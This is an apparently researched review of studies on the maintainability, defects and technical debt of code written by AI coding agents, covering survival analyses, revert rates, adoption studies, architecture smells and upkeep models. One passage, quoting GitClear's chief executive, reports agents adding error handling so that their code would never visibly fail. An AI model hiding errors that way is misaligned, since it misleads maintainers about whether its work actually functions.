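The 77.3% of issues missing from the latest version weren't necessarily repaired. Issues count as resolved if somebody deletes or rewrites the whole file. The researchers also scanned every branch, so issues on branches that were never merged would be missing from the latest version. When two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand, 14 were false alarms and 15 were wrongly labeled as surviving or resolved.

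The assistants removed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they introduced (432,748), though deleting smelly code counted as removing the smell. They introduced about three security problems for every two they removed.

The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether 9.1% or 22.7% is high. Liu and colleagues left one out because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so a group of supposedly human commits would contain an unknown amount of AI-written code. Earlier research that they cite found that smells in human code also linger for a long time. The number of surviving issues had passed 100,000 by February 2026, but nearly half of the commits were less than three months old, so much of that growth reflects how quickly people adopted the tools. The study also doesn't cover architecture.

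### Compared with human code

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed the lines that agents and people added to 182 public repositories between May 2025 and May 2026, until a later commit changed or deleted them. They compare agent and human lines using a hazard ratio. A ratio of 1 means that an agent's line is as likely to be changed or deleted at any given moment as a human line of the same age in the same project, and a ratio of 2 means that it is twice as likely.

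For changes of any kind, the agent-to-human ratio was 1.11, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.45, so there was no clear difference. For corrective work, mostly bug fixes, it was 1.49. Within 180 days of merging, a bug fix had changed only 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. Agents also introduced 14% more security warnings per line of code than people did, and 51% more of the severe ones.

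*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that within 30 days of merging, 4.5% of agent pull requests received a follow-up fix that the researchers could verify, about 1.6 times the rate for human pull requests. The researchers could barely tell from information available at the time of merging which pull requests would need a fix, and they conclude that somebody has to read the code.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared 33,596 agent pull requests with 4,027 human ones and argues that the choice of agent matters more than whether an agent was involved. This is the share of merged pull requests that a revert (a commit that undoes earlier work) followed within 90 days:

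| Author | Reverted |
|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| Humans | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from the human group. Kraishan looked for revert-style messages in later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, so the measure would seem to also count reverts of other people's work in a busy file. That might be why the human figure is so high. Only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from the 810 repositories that supplied the human ones, so some of Codex's advantage may be due to the projects that used it.

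Another of Kraishan's results probably comes from how he calculates it, dividing the number of later commits to the file by the size of the pull request. Claude Code does best by far, with a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines against 5.3 for humans. But the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines and the median human one 52. If three commits followed each of them, Claude Code would score 0.6 and the human 5.8, which is nearly the whole reported gap.

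In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) found that agent-written code changed less often than human code. They followed the lines of 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025. By then, later commits had changed 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of human lines. Within the same repository, agents' lines had a hazard ratio of 0.83 relative to human lines. The difference came from Copilot and Codex, while Devin's code changed about as often as human code.

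### Why the results conflict

These researchers counted different events. An agent's line can change as often as a human's overall and still need more bug fixes, if people change it less often for other reasons. Xia and Miller's data fit this explanation, since agents' lines were about half as likely as human ones to change in a commit about style or formatting.

Studies of the same event can disagree because they weight code differently. Rahman and colleagues give the invented example of a repository with 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody ever changes. The share of human code that changed is 91% if every line counts equally and 1% if every pull request does. Their own finding also depends on the weighting, since agent code no longer differed significantly from human code when every line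 counted equally.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by the same researchers, reanalyses their data in 88 reasonable ways. One pull request to pdfme, a library for making PDF files, contains 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and later commits changed only 4.8% of Devin's lines in it. In a comparison across repositories, Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90 when every line counts equally, 1.19 when every pull request does, and 1.56 when every block of neighbouring lines does.

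Lines in one project often change together, for example when somebody reformats a folder, so the 644,177 lines amount to far fewer independent observations. If the analysis ignores this, Devin's code changes significantly sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories. If it accounts for this, only three of those differences remain significant, no more than the researchers got after shuffling the labels at random. The result for the other agents was more robust. Their code changed later than human code in 42 of 44 estimates, though many of these differences weren't significant and most of the effect came from Copilot.

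Another weakness is how studies determine why a commit changed a line. Many search commit messages for keywords. In *Will It Survive?*, a search for "auth", meant to find security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add. Correcting this mistake reduced the share of commits changing agent code that were classified as preventive work from 29.7% to 3.9%.

When Rahman and colleagues applied a design similar to Xia and Miller's to their own data, the hazard ratio for corrective work was 0.68 with keyword labels and 1.37 with labels from language models, and neither was statistically significant. Xia and Miller labeled commits more carefully, combining rules with a language model. Their labels closely matched a person's on a sample of 100 commits, so their main result, a hazard ratio of 1.49, may well be right. Rahman and colleagues' dataset is too small to confirm it or rule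 it out.

The results also vary widely between projects. In the weave project, later commits changed 17% of the agents' lines and 93% of the human ones. In mini-qr, they changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of the human ones. These percentages come from as few as 30 lines, but Xia and Miller found the same spread across their 182 projects, and it is not visible in an average ratio near 1.

### Who wrote it, and for what task

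The studies don't cover the same agents. Codex accounts for 87% of the pull requests in AIDev, the public collection that Kraishan and Rahman and colleagues used, but it isn't among Liu and colleagues' five assistants. AIDev's Codex pull requests were identified by their branch names, while Liu and colleagues looked at authors and commit messages, which is probably why they found few Codex commits. AIDev's pull requests end in the summer of 2025, so they come from agents that are well over a year old, while Liu and colleagues' data run to March 2026.

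Pull requests in both the agent group and the human group can be mislabeled. Rahman and colleagues read a sample of 325 pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. In 67% of them the agent had made all the substantive changes, in 22% a person had shared the work, in 6% a person had done all of it, and the rest were unclear. They also checked 200 pull requests from the human group and estimated that 21% came from simple automation, such as programs that update dependencies, and 5.5% showed signs of an AI tool. The automation added very few lines, so it hardly affects the results. Hidden AI use is a bigger concern because it makes the two groups look more alike than they are, and nobody can measure how much of it leaves no trace.

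Agents and people also do different work. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 39.9% of 213 agent pull requests combined several purposes, compared with 12.2% of human ones. Rahman and colleagues found that Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code worked on bug fixes somewhat more often than people did. They therefore also compared code within the same repository and type of task, and these agents' code was still modified at a lower rate than people's (hazard ratio 0.77). That is reassuring, but the task types are broad, so a new button and a new payment system both count as features.

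*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving agents and people identical tasks, so that differences between tasks don't skew the comparison. The researchers will take issues that people resolved before 2021, which keeps AI-written code out of the human group. They will restore each repository to its state just before the fix, ask agents to resolve the same issue without access to the later history, and run the same static analysis on both fixes. So far they have published only the design and hypotheses, which stops them from adjusting the questions to fit the results.

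One weakness of the design is that, as in CodeThread, a model may have seen the real fixes in training. Another is that Coppola and colleagues will estimate how debt would build up over many releases by adding up the differences between the paired fixes, as if these were independent. They acknowledge that this is an approximation. In a real project, one agent's fix becomes part of the code that later agents read and perhaps copy.

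### Code that nobody changes

A line of code that stays the same for a year may be correct, but it may also be unused, or so confusing that people work around it. The rebate code that the web shop's developer overlooked would rank among the shop's most durable code by the measures in these studies.

Rahman and colleagues tried to check whether agent code survives only because its faults surface late. If so, they reasoned, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the commits that change it than for human code. The share was 35.6% for agent code and 32.5% for human code, a small difference that could be due to chance. This is decent evidence against a wave of late bug fixes in 2025, but it doesn't cover faults that nobody had found by the end of that year.

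In the first two weeks after merging, agent and human lines changed at the same rate. So people weren't throwing agent code away soon after accepting it, which is what the researchers had set out to test. Agent lines changed less often than human lines only later, with a hazard ratio of 0.65 after 90 days. One reason is that agents tended to work in files that changed less often. Adjusting for each file's age and recent activity removed about a quarter of the overall difference. The rest could be because the agents' code was better or because it was less important.

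Liu and colleagues found 105,364 surviving issues, so code can stay unchanged and still have known faults. In December 2024, Devin added a web request without a timeout to a search tool, and the request still had no timeout in the latest version they analysed. A similar missing timeout caused an urgent alert at OpenAI.

If agents build around a structure they should have adjusted, as Hansson saw at Basecamp, the old code can also look durable because all its lines count as survivors. The new lines count as survivors too, until somebody cleans them up. In these studies, nobody asked the developers why they had left a piece of code as it was.

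### What review filters out

Studies of merged code leave out the code that reviewers rejected. To estimate how much that might be, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by five models and decide on each as they would in real life. The patches were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks behind CodeThread, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also received 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and were not told who had written each patch.

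The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written patches, even though their own projects had merged all of them. METR therefore counts a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model scores 50% if maintainers accept 34% of its patches. On that scale, models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agent patches that passed the tests.

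Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem, or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. The acceptance rate barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models.

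The agents had one attempt each and couldn't respond to comments, as human contributors can, so METR doesn't regard the result as a limit on what they can do. The newest model in the test is also more than a year old. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers not to mind if a patch lacked tests, which favoured the agents. The 68% shows how much the outcome of a review depends on who does it and when.

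A project that relies on its tests and skips review would have merged all 265 patches. For each of 177 real repositories, Xia and Miller calculated a hazard ratio for how much sooner agents' lines changed than human lines, then tested whether six project characteristics could explain the differences between repositories. Only the share of pull requests merged without any review had a significant effect. Each additional ten percentage points was associated with a hazard ratio about 6% higher. At that rate, a project that merges 70% of its pull requests unreviewed would have a ratio about a third higher than one that merges 20% that way.

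The evidence for this is thin. The interval for the effect only just excludes zero, and all six characteristics together explain 6% of the variation between projects. The outcome counts any change to a line, including improvements, so it doesn't measure defects. Xia and Miller also write that weak testing was associated with more maintenance, but their table shows the opposite: projects that changed more test files had somewhat higher ratios, though not significantly. The review figure covers all of a project's pull requests, not just those by agents, so the study can't show that the unreviewed changes were the ones that needed work later.

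Differences in review might also explain some of the differences between agents. Copilot's pull requests received 3.6 human reviews on average in Kraishan's data, more than any other agent's, and Copilot's code outlasted human code most reliably in Rahman and colleagues' analyses. Reviewers may have removed the parts that would otherwise have needed changing. Testing this would require comparing reviewed and unreviewed pull requests by the same agent in the same project.

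## Projects and firms before and after adopting coding agents

Studies that follow single commits can show how long a fault lasts, but adopting an agent may also change the whole project. Developers may write more code, organise it differently, or slow down as it gets harder to work with. To detect such changes, researchers compare projects before and after adoption.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor. It dated adoption from the first commit that touched a `.cursorrules` file or `.cursor` folder, where teams can give Cursor standing instructions. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and half had no more than three contributors.

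### Comparing two changes

A simple before-and-after comparison would blame Cursor for everything that happened after it arrived, including things that would have happened anyway. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which also tracks similar projects that didn't adopt the tool. Here is an invented example with the average number of static analysis warnings per project:

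| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopt Cursor | 400 | 560 | 40% |
| Similar projects that don't | 300 | 360 | 20% |

Warnings grew by 40% in the adopters' projects and by 20% in the other projects, which didn't use Cursor. At the 20% rate, the adopters would have reached 480 warnings. They reached 560, so the estimated effect of Cursor is 80 extra warnings, or about 17%. Comparing the two groups only at the end would give a gap of 56%, because the adopters started with more warnings.

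The method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without Cursor. This would be wrong if, for example, teams tended to adopt Cursor just as they began a big new feature. He and colleagues picked 1,380 comparison projects with the same main programming language and a similar history of activity, and found no significant difference in trend between the groups in the months before adoption. That makes the assumption more plausible, but it can't rule out that a team's plans changed in the month it adopted Cursor.

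Developers of the comparison projects may also have used chatbots or code completion without leaving a trace, so the result is the effect of adding Cursor to whatever tools developers were already using.

### Two fast months

| Outcome | Average change after adoption | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | Yes |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
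| Code complexity | +41.6% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |

Complexity here means SonarQube's "cognitive complexity", a measure similar to cyclomatic complexity that gives extra weight to nested logic. It is a total for the whole codebase, so it rises when a project grows, even if the new code is no more complicated than the old.

The extra output came almost entirely in the first two months. Commits rose by 55.4% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, and developers added three to five times as many lines as usual in the first month. After that, neither measure differed significantly from what the researchers expected without Cursor, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

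Most of the warnings came from the amount of new code. After He and colleagues adjusted for codebase size, adopters no longer had significantly more warnings than other projects. They still had about 9% more complexity, which suggests that code written with Cursor was somewhat more complicated than code written without it.

### Did the debt slow later work?

If complicated code is harder to extend, a project should produce less in the months after its complexity rises. This is hard to test, because a busy month raises complexity and a quiet one often follows for unrelated reasons, such as the end of a big feature. He et al. used a statistical method that predicts each month's complexity from its values two and three months earlier, then relates the predicted part to the lines added in the following month. The method relies on those older values not affecting later output in any other way.

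They found that higher complexity and more warnings both reduced later output, but the size of the effect is less clear. The paper's text gives a drop of 64.5% when complexity doubles and 50.3% when warnings double. The coefficients in its table are −0.718 and −0.588. If both sides of the equation are logarithms, as elsewhere in the paper, doubling complexity would reduce output by about 39% and doubling warnings would reduce it by about 33%. These smaller figures also fit the researchers' estimate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel Cursor's boost.

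Complexity actually rose by 41.6%, which by the same formula would reduce the lines added by about 22%. The extra complexity may therefore have slowed these projects noticeably, but it can't explain why the whole gain disappeared after two months. He et al. suspect that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, got frustrated and stopped using it. The gain in output continued in months when somebody was still editing the Cursor instructions, but this is weak evidence, because somebody was also busy with the project in those months.

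Lines added are a poor measure of speed. An agent that writes 700 lines where 35 would do, as Hansson described, looks twenty times as productive as one that writes the 35.

The data end in August 2025, and Cursor made its agent the default only in February of that year, so the study describes early agents. A more recent paper, *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation* (2026), reports that established open-source projects became modestly more complex after adopting a coding agent. The researchers also examined whether agents crowd out new contributors, but found no decline in their participation.

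### Architecture in Java projects

A project can have complicated functions and a sound architecture, or the reverse. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) applied the same method to architecture. It compared 74 Java projects that showed signs of agent use, mostly of Claude Code, with 77 similar projects that didn't, from six months before adoption to six months after.

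Every month they ran Arcan, a program that maps which parts of a project depend on which and looks for four architectural smells. In the web shop, these might look like this:

| Smell | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic dependency | Parts depend on each other in a circle | Pricing asks the customer package who is a member, and the customer package asks pricing for past discounts |
| Unstable dependency | A package depends on a less stable one | Pricing, which nine packages use, relies on a promotions package that changes whenever one of eight others does |
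| Hub-like dependency | Many parts use a component that itself uses many others | Twenty parts use the order component, and it uses twenty more |
| God component | One package is too large and does too much | A single package handles pricing, payment, stock and email |

A package's instability is the number of packages it uses, divided by that number plus the number of packages that use it. If pricing uses one package and nine use pricing, its instability is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. If promotions uses eight packages and two use it, its instability is 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8. Pricing shouldn't depend on promotions, because a change in any of those eight packages could force changes in promotions, then in pricing and everything built on it.

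After adoption, the number of smells rose by 1.1%, which is indistinguishable from zero (95% interval about −8% to +11%), while the projects' size grew by 12.8%. Smell density, the number of smells per thousand lines, fell by 6.7% on average and was down by about 9.5% six months after adoption.

The fall in density is not an improvement, because density drops whenever a project adds code without adding smells. Suppose a project has 50,000 lines and 150 smells, or 3 per thousand lines. An agent adds 6,400 lines (12.8%) without creating or removing any smells. The density falls about 11%, to 2.66, but all 150 smells are still there, and breaking the circular dependency between pricing and customers takes as much work as before. Larsen and Moghaddam make this point themselves and advise other researchers to report smells and lines separately.

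Counts alone can mislead in the other direction, as they did in the MetaGPT experiment.

The Java result seems to conflict with the large rise in complexity at the Cursor projects. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code inside packages while respecting the boundaries between them. An agent can also avoid adding dependencies by copying code. The web shop's three discount calculations create no architectural smells, and replacing them with one shared function would add dependencies on the pricing module. Arcan doesn't distinguish between avoiding a bad dependency and avoiding a useful one. Neither explanation has been tested.

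(They also compare the Cursor study's 30.3% rise in warnings with its 28.6% rise in lines, and conclude that the code got slightly worse per line. But the second figure is the rise in lines added each month, not in the size of the projects, so the comparison doesn't work.)

The finding of no change also has limits. An average project had 333 cyclic dependencies and fewer than ten smells of each other kind, so the total mostly reflects cycles. Unstable dependencies rose by 5.8%, which could be chance because the researchers tested four kinds of smell. They also lost 24 of the 180 matched projects because Arcan ran out of memory, and dropped another five that had too little history. Many of the 24 were among the largest projects, where architecture matters most.

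All of the projects had an established structure before adopting coding agents, and six months is a short time for that structure to decay. The study therefore can't show what happens when agents design a system from the beginning, as they did at OpenAI.

### A firm that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 of their pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Hao He also led the Cursor study. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code, so the researchers regard it as close to a best case.

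| | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests got larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

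It is harder to tell how much of the increase AI caused. Developers started using the tools in different months, so He and colleagues could again use difference-in-differences. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then grew with use to roughly 1.5 times the old level. The rest of the doubling happened for everyone at about the same time in early 2026, and might have come from better models, AI reviewers, or something unrelated to AI.

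The gain also varied with the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by an estimated 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age itself may not explain the difference. Still, the study is not good evidence that a company with mostly old code would double its output.

The company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines during the study, leaving more code to maintain. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment.

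### What a revert rate can reveal

He and colleagues found that, despite the thinner review, reverts (pull requests made to undo an earlier one) fell slightly as a share of all the company's pull requests.

The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, a developer still made 1.4 times as many reverts as without AI, and 1.8 times as many pull requests in total. A company that started with 1,000 pull requests and 20 reverts a month (invented figures) would then have 1,800 pull requests and 28 reverts. The share of reverts would fall from 2% to about 1.6%, but developers would undo eight more changes a month.

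Reverts work best on faults that people notice quickly and can trace to one change. If a new version of the checkout page crashes, the team can restore the page within minutes by reverting the pull request. If lenient review had let many more such faults through, the revert rate would probably have risen, so a flat rate is fairly good evidence that the company's products didn't suddenly start breaking.

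Design faults rarely lead to a revert. The web shop's five checks for whether an order had left the warehouse caused trouble only once customers could collect their orders. The team might then revert the pull request that added collection, and the revert rate would count a sound change as faulty. Reverting the five checks would remove the cancel button and four other features that people use, so somebody would edit all five instead, and none of that work would count as a revert.

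Reverting a change also gets harder with time, because later code comes to depend on it. And teams have less reason to revert when an agent can write a repair in a few minutes. By the same estimate, the company's bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6-fold and its new features 2.1-fold. The researchers couldn't see the issue tracker, so they don't know whether these fixes were for old bugs or for new ones from AI-written code.

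He et al. checked whether AI-written pull requests led to more repair work by looking at what developers did next. Within seven days of merging one, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. So developers who used AI were busier in general, with no clear sign that they were repairing their own work. The test doesn't show whether a fix concerned the same code, and it misses anything that breaks after two weeks. He et al. conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower harm, including to maintainability.

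### GitClear's 623 million changes

GitClear, which measures developers' work, and GitKraken, which makes tools for managing code, looked for slower costs in a much larger collection. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), they analysed 623 million code changes made between 2023 and 2026. These are the main changes over that period:

| Measure | Change |
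|---|---|
| Duplicated blocks of five or more lines | +81% |
| Code that hides errors | +47% |
| Calls to other functions in new code | −35% |
| Moved code | −70% |
| Changes to code that nobody had touched for a year | −74% |

Moved code is a proxy for reuse. If a developer at the web shop moves the discount formula from the checkout to the pricing module so that other pages can call it, the lines disappear from one file and reappear in another. A fall in moved code suggests that developers do this less often. The fall in calls to other functions also suggests less reuse, and it would fit the idea that copying kept the Java projects' dependencies tidy.

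Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, who wrote the report, explains that when errors are hidden, maintainers have to work out which error handling someone added for a reason and which an agent added so that its code would never fail. In the example based on CodeThread, a maintainer would have this problem with the shipping function that charged American customers nothing.

Duplication rose far more here than in the Cursor study, where the 7.0% increase could have been due to chance. The two studies measure duplication differently. GitClear looks for repeats of five lines in new changes, whereas SonarQube usually requires ten repeated statements or 100 repeated tokens and calculates their share of the whole codebase. A lot of new duplication can therefore raise that share only slightly in a large codebase.

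GitKraken and GitClear both sell measurements of code quality, so they benefit when managers worry about it, though this doesn't make their numbers wrong. GitKraken's *State of AI* (2026) advertises a survey with the line "Everyone feels faster. Almost nobody can prove it", on a site that sells analytics to engineering managers. GitClear's *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output*, an earlier report, offers to produce the same figures for the reader's own team.

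The bigger problem is that the figures show a trend without a comparison group, which the other three studies have. AI coding tools spread between 2023 and 2026, but the mix of companies and projects in the data may also have changed. If more of the projects were young, for instance, fewer would contain year-old code to change. Some of the shift also predates coding agents. According to GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics*, moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10% in 2025, while copied code rose from 8% to 18%. For much of that time, developers used AI mainly to complete lines or answer questions.

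Percentages like these can fall even if developers reuse as much code as before. Suppose a team changes 1,000 lines a month and 100 of them are moved code. If agents help it change 3,300 lines and it still moves 100, the share of moved code falls from 10% to 3%, a drop of 70%. Extra lines also distort smell density, but there they make the code look better, while here they make it look worse. The number of moved lines would show how much of the drop comes from extra code.

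LeadDev also reports that only a quarter of the commits were AI-assisted. If all commits were the same size, the AI-assisted ones contained no moved code, and everybody else worked as before, the share of moved code would fall by 25%. For AI alone to cause a 70% drop, the AI-assisted commits would have to be about seven times as large as the others. That is possible, since in Kraishan's data the median Claude Code pull request was nearly ten times as large as the median human one. But developers may also have used AI without any record of it, or refactored less for reasons unrelated to AI.

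Harding sees some signs of improvement. Duplication grew less in the latest data than it had before, and churn, the rewriting of recent code, rose only somewhat. He is more worried that developers are neglecting old code.

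## Who cleans up and what it costs

Counts of warnings, reverts and duplicated lines don't show how much time a team will have left for new work. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each month of feature work adds upkeep (bug fixes, library updates, small repairs) that takes 2% of a month in every later month. A developer then has 98% of the second month left for features. Those features need upkeep too, so about 96% of the third month is left. After t months the share is 0.98^t, or 48% after three years.

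Suppose the team now uses coding agents that multiply its output by a factor k. The agents' code for a feature needs c times as much upkeep as handwritten code for the same feature.

```text
share of time left for features after t months = (1 − 0.02 × k × c)^t
features built per month at that point         = k × (1 − 0.02 × k × c)^t
```

With agents that double output (k = 2), this is what a team builds per month, where 1 is a full month of feature work by hand:

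| Team | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months | Total it can ever build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 50 |
| Agents, half the upkeep (c = 0.5) | 1.57 | 1.23 | 0.97 | 100 |
| Agents, same upkeep (c = 1) | 1.23 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 50 |
| Agents, double the upkeep (c = 2) | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 25 |

If agents' code needs as much upkeep as human code, the monthly output of a team using agents falls below that of a team without them after about 34 months. If it needs twice as much, this happens after about 11 months. If it needs half as much, the gain is permanent, because the team writes code twice as fast but loses time to upkeep at the same rate as the team without agents.

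The last column shows that the total a team can ever build depends on c and not on k. Output summed over all future months is k / (0.02 × k × c), and k cancels out, leaving 50 / c. Faster agents still help, because the team reaches that total sooner. With c = 1, the team with agents has built about 37 months' worth of features by month 34, and the other team about 25. The monthly output of the team with agents falls below the other team's only because it has a bigger product to maintain. With c = 2, the team with agents falls behind in monthly output and, after about 31 months, in total features built as well.

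### Changing the assumptions

If upkeep is 1% instead of 2%, break-even comes after about 68 months for c = 1 and 23 months for c = 2. At 2% upkeep and c = 1, agents that triple output keep their advantage for only 26 months instead of 34, and for the gain to be permanent, c would have to be a third.

The formula also treats every feature as permanent. Suppose 1% of the existing upkeep disappears each month because the team deletes unused features or tidies old code. Output then levels off instead of shrinking towards zero, settling at 0.33 without agents, 0.40 with agents and c = 1, and 0.22 with agents and c = 2. This much cleanup is enough to make the agents' advantage last at c = 1, but not at c = 2.

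Agents can also do the upkeep. Since c measures time, it depends on how much repair the code needs and how fast the team repairs it. If agents write code as good as a person's and halve the time each repair takes, c is 0.5. For c to reach 2 at that repair speed, their code would have to need four times as much repair as a person's.

The consultant James Shore (2026) argues in a May post, *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, that agents must reduce maintenance in proportion to the speed they add, so an agent that doubles the amount of code must halve the maintenance per unit of code. He assumes that a month of coding creates 10 days of maintenance in the first year and 5 days (about 2% of working time) in each later year. His hypothetical team adopts agents after three years, when it already has a lot of code to maintain. Its productivity returns to the pre-agent level after 5 months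 if maintenance per unit of code doubles, and after 19 months if it stays the same.

Shore adds that a team can't undo this by no longer using agents, because the code stays. In the illustration, a team that stops after a year at c = 2 has 37% of its time left for features, compared with 78% for a team that never started.

He calls the model imperfect and invites readers to change the numbers in his spreadsheet. He has no measurement of c, and neither do the studies of public repositories. The nearest figure is Xia and Miller's estimate that bug fixes reach agent-written lines about 1.5 times as fast as human-written lines. A c of 1.5 would put the break-even at 17 months. But their estimate is based on lines rather than features and doesn't account for how long each fix took.

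### One file of 17,155 lines

The steady cleanup in the illustration also costs something. Giles Edwards-Alexander of Thoughtworks tried to measure what it saves in *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026). Agents, mostly Claude Code, had written him an application of about 150,000 lines, and he had read hardly any of it. He saw an agent editing line 4,000 of a file that contained all the code for reading and writing stored data. The file eventually reached 17,155 lines, and every query in it repeated the same set-up.

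People are faster the second time they make the same change, which spoils a comparison of the code before and after refactoring. Edwards-Alexander avoided this by using fresh agent sessions. He wrote one request, for code that records which items a user is watching, and had a new agent carry it out on the original file. He then discarded the result, had Claude apply one step of a refactoring plan, and gave the same request to another new agent. He repeated this through 15 steps.

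| Stage | Lines in the data code | Largest file | Input tokens for the change | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refactoring | 17,155 | 17,155 | 159,564 | 1,705 |
| After step 6 | 16,469 | 16,469 | 171,251 | 2,036 |
| After step 11 | 16,535 | 11,122 | 133,016 | 2,460 |
| After step 14 | 16,553 | 7,225 | 107,205 | 2,453 |
| After step 15 | 16,608 | 3,695 | 27,360 | 2,113 |

The change ended up needing 83% fewer input tokens, although the code shrank by only 3%. The first six steps moved repeated code into shared functions and saved no tokens. The saving came from dividing the file by subject, so that an agent could open just the part it needed. Edwards-Alexander thinks, but didn't test, that the early steps made a sensible division possible and that dividing the file at random would have helped much less.

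This saving is much larger than the roughly 7% that Trivedi and Schmitt found from tidy code, probably because this case is close to the worst. The first agent's 159,564 tokens work out to about 37 characters per line, which suggests that it read the whole file. An agent that fetches selected ranges of lines, as Opus 5 often does, would have saved less.

The refactoring saved 39.7 cents per change. Edwards-Alexander forgot to count the tokens it used, but puts the upper limit at five million. If those tokens cost the same on average as the tokens saved, the cleanup paid for itself after at most 38 similar changes. The real number could be higher because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

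The measurements are rough. He estimated tokens by dividing characters by four, ran each stage once, and didn't report whether the discarded changes worked. Three pairs of neighbouring steps have identical figures, down to the second, so the 16 rows of results probably contain 13 separate measurements.

His account of the refactoring may matter more to other teams than the 83%. His usual process already told agents to refactor, but they had left this file alone. Claude produced a good plan only after he named the file, said what he thought was wrong with it, and asked for a particular style of refactoring. It then skipped the most valuable step, and he had to send it back after six hours and 40 minutes.

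*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues) found the same weakness on a larger scale. Agents carried out refactorings well when the request spelled them out. Given only a general area to improve, GPT-5.2 scored 7.9% for agreement with human developers' choices, and 15.1% when it planned first. GPT-5.2 is now old, but Edwards-Alexander's experiment showed the same weakness in the summer of 2026.

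### Hiring someone else

Many owners of agent-written code can't tell an agent what is wrong with it, so they pay somebody who can. Skinner (2026), in *Cleaning up after AI rockstar developers*, describes spending years rescuing projects after a brilliant but careless programmer had left. He enjoyed that work because the programmer at least had some design in mind. He compares agent-written code, which comes from many separate chats, to the work of hundreds of such programmers who each added one feature or fix. He writes that there is sometimes too much technical debt to fix.

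Both freelancers and established companies do this cleanup. Hamid Siddiqi, a freelancer quoted in Gizmodo's summary of reporting by 404 Media, has sold the service since late 2023 and works with 15 to 20 regular clients. The Austin software firm gmware reports that cleanup has grown from an occasional favour into steady work.

One consultant's service page, *AI-Generated Code Audit*, offers three to five days of reading the code, followed by a ranked list of problems with a rough price for fixing each. He looks first at security, changes to the format of stored data, concurrency and error handling. Faults in these areas pass review and then appear in real use. Ugly code is further down the list, which fits CodeThread's finding that differences in behaviour did more harm than untidiness.

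The next step is to sort the code. According to Redwerk's *Vibe Coding Cleanup Specialist*, the client pays for a judgment about which parts are an asset, which are a liability and which need attention this week. gmware chooses between refactoring a part, rewriting it and wrapping it, which usually means putting a clean interface around the old code and leaving the code itself unchanged. Sometimes it advises against cleaning up, which can be sensible by Fowler's account of interest on technical debt.

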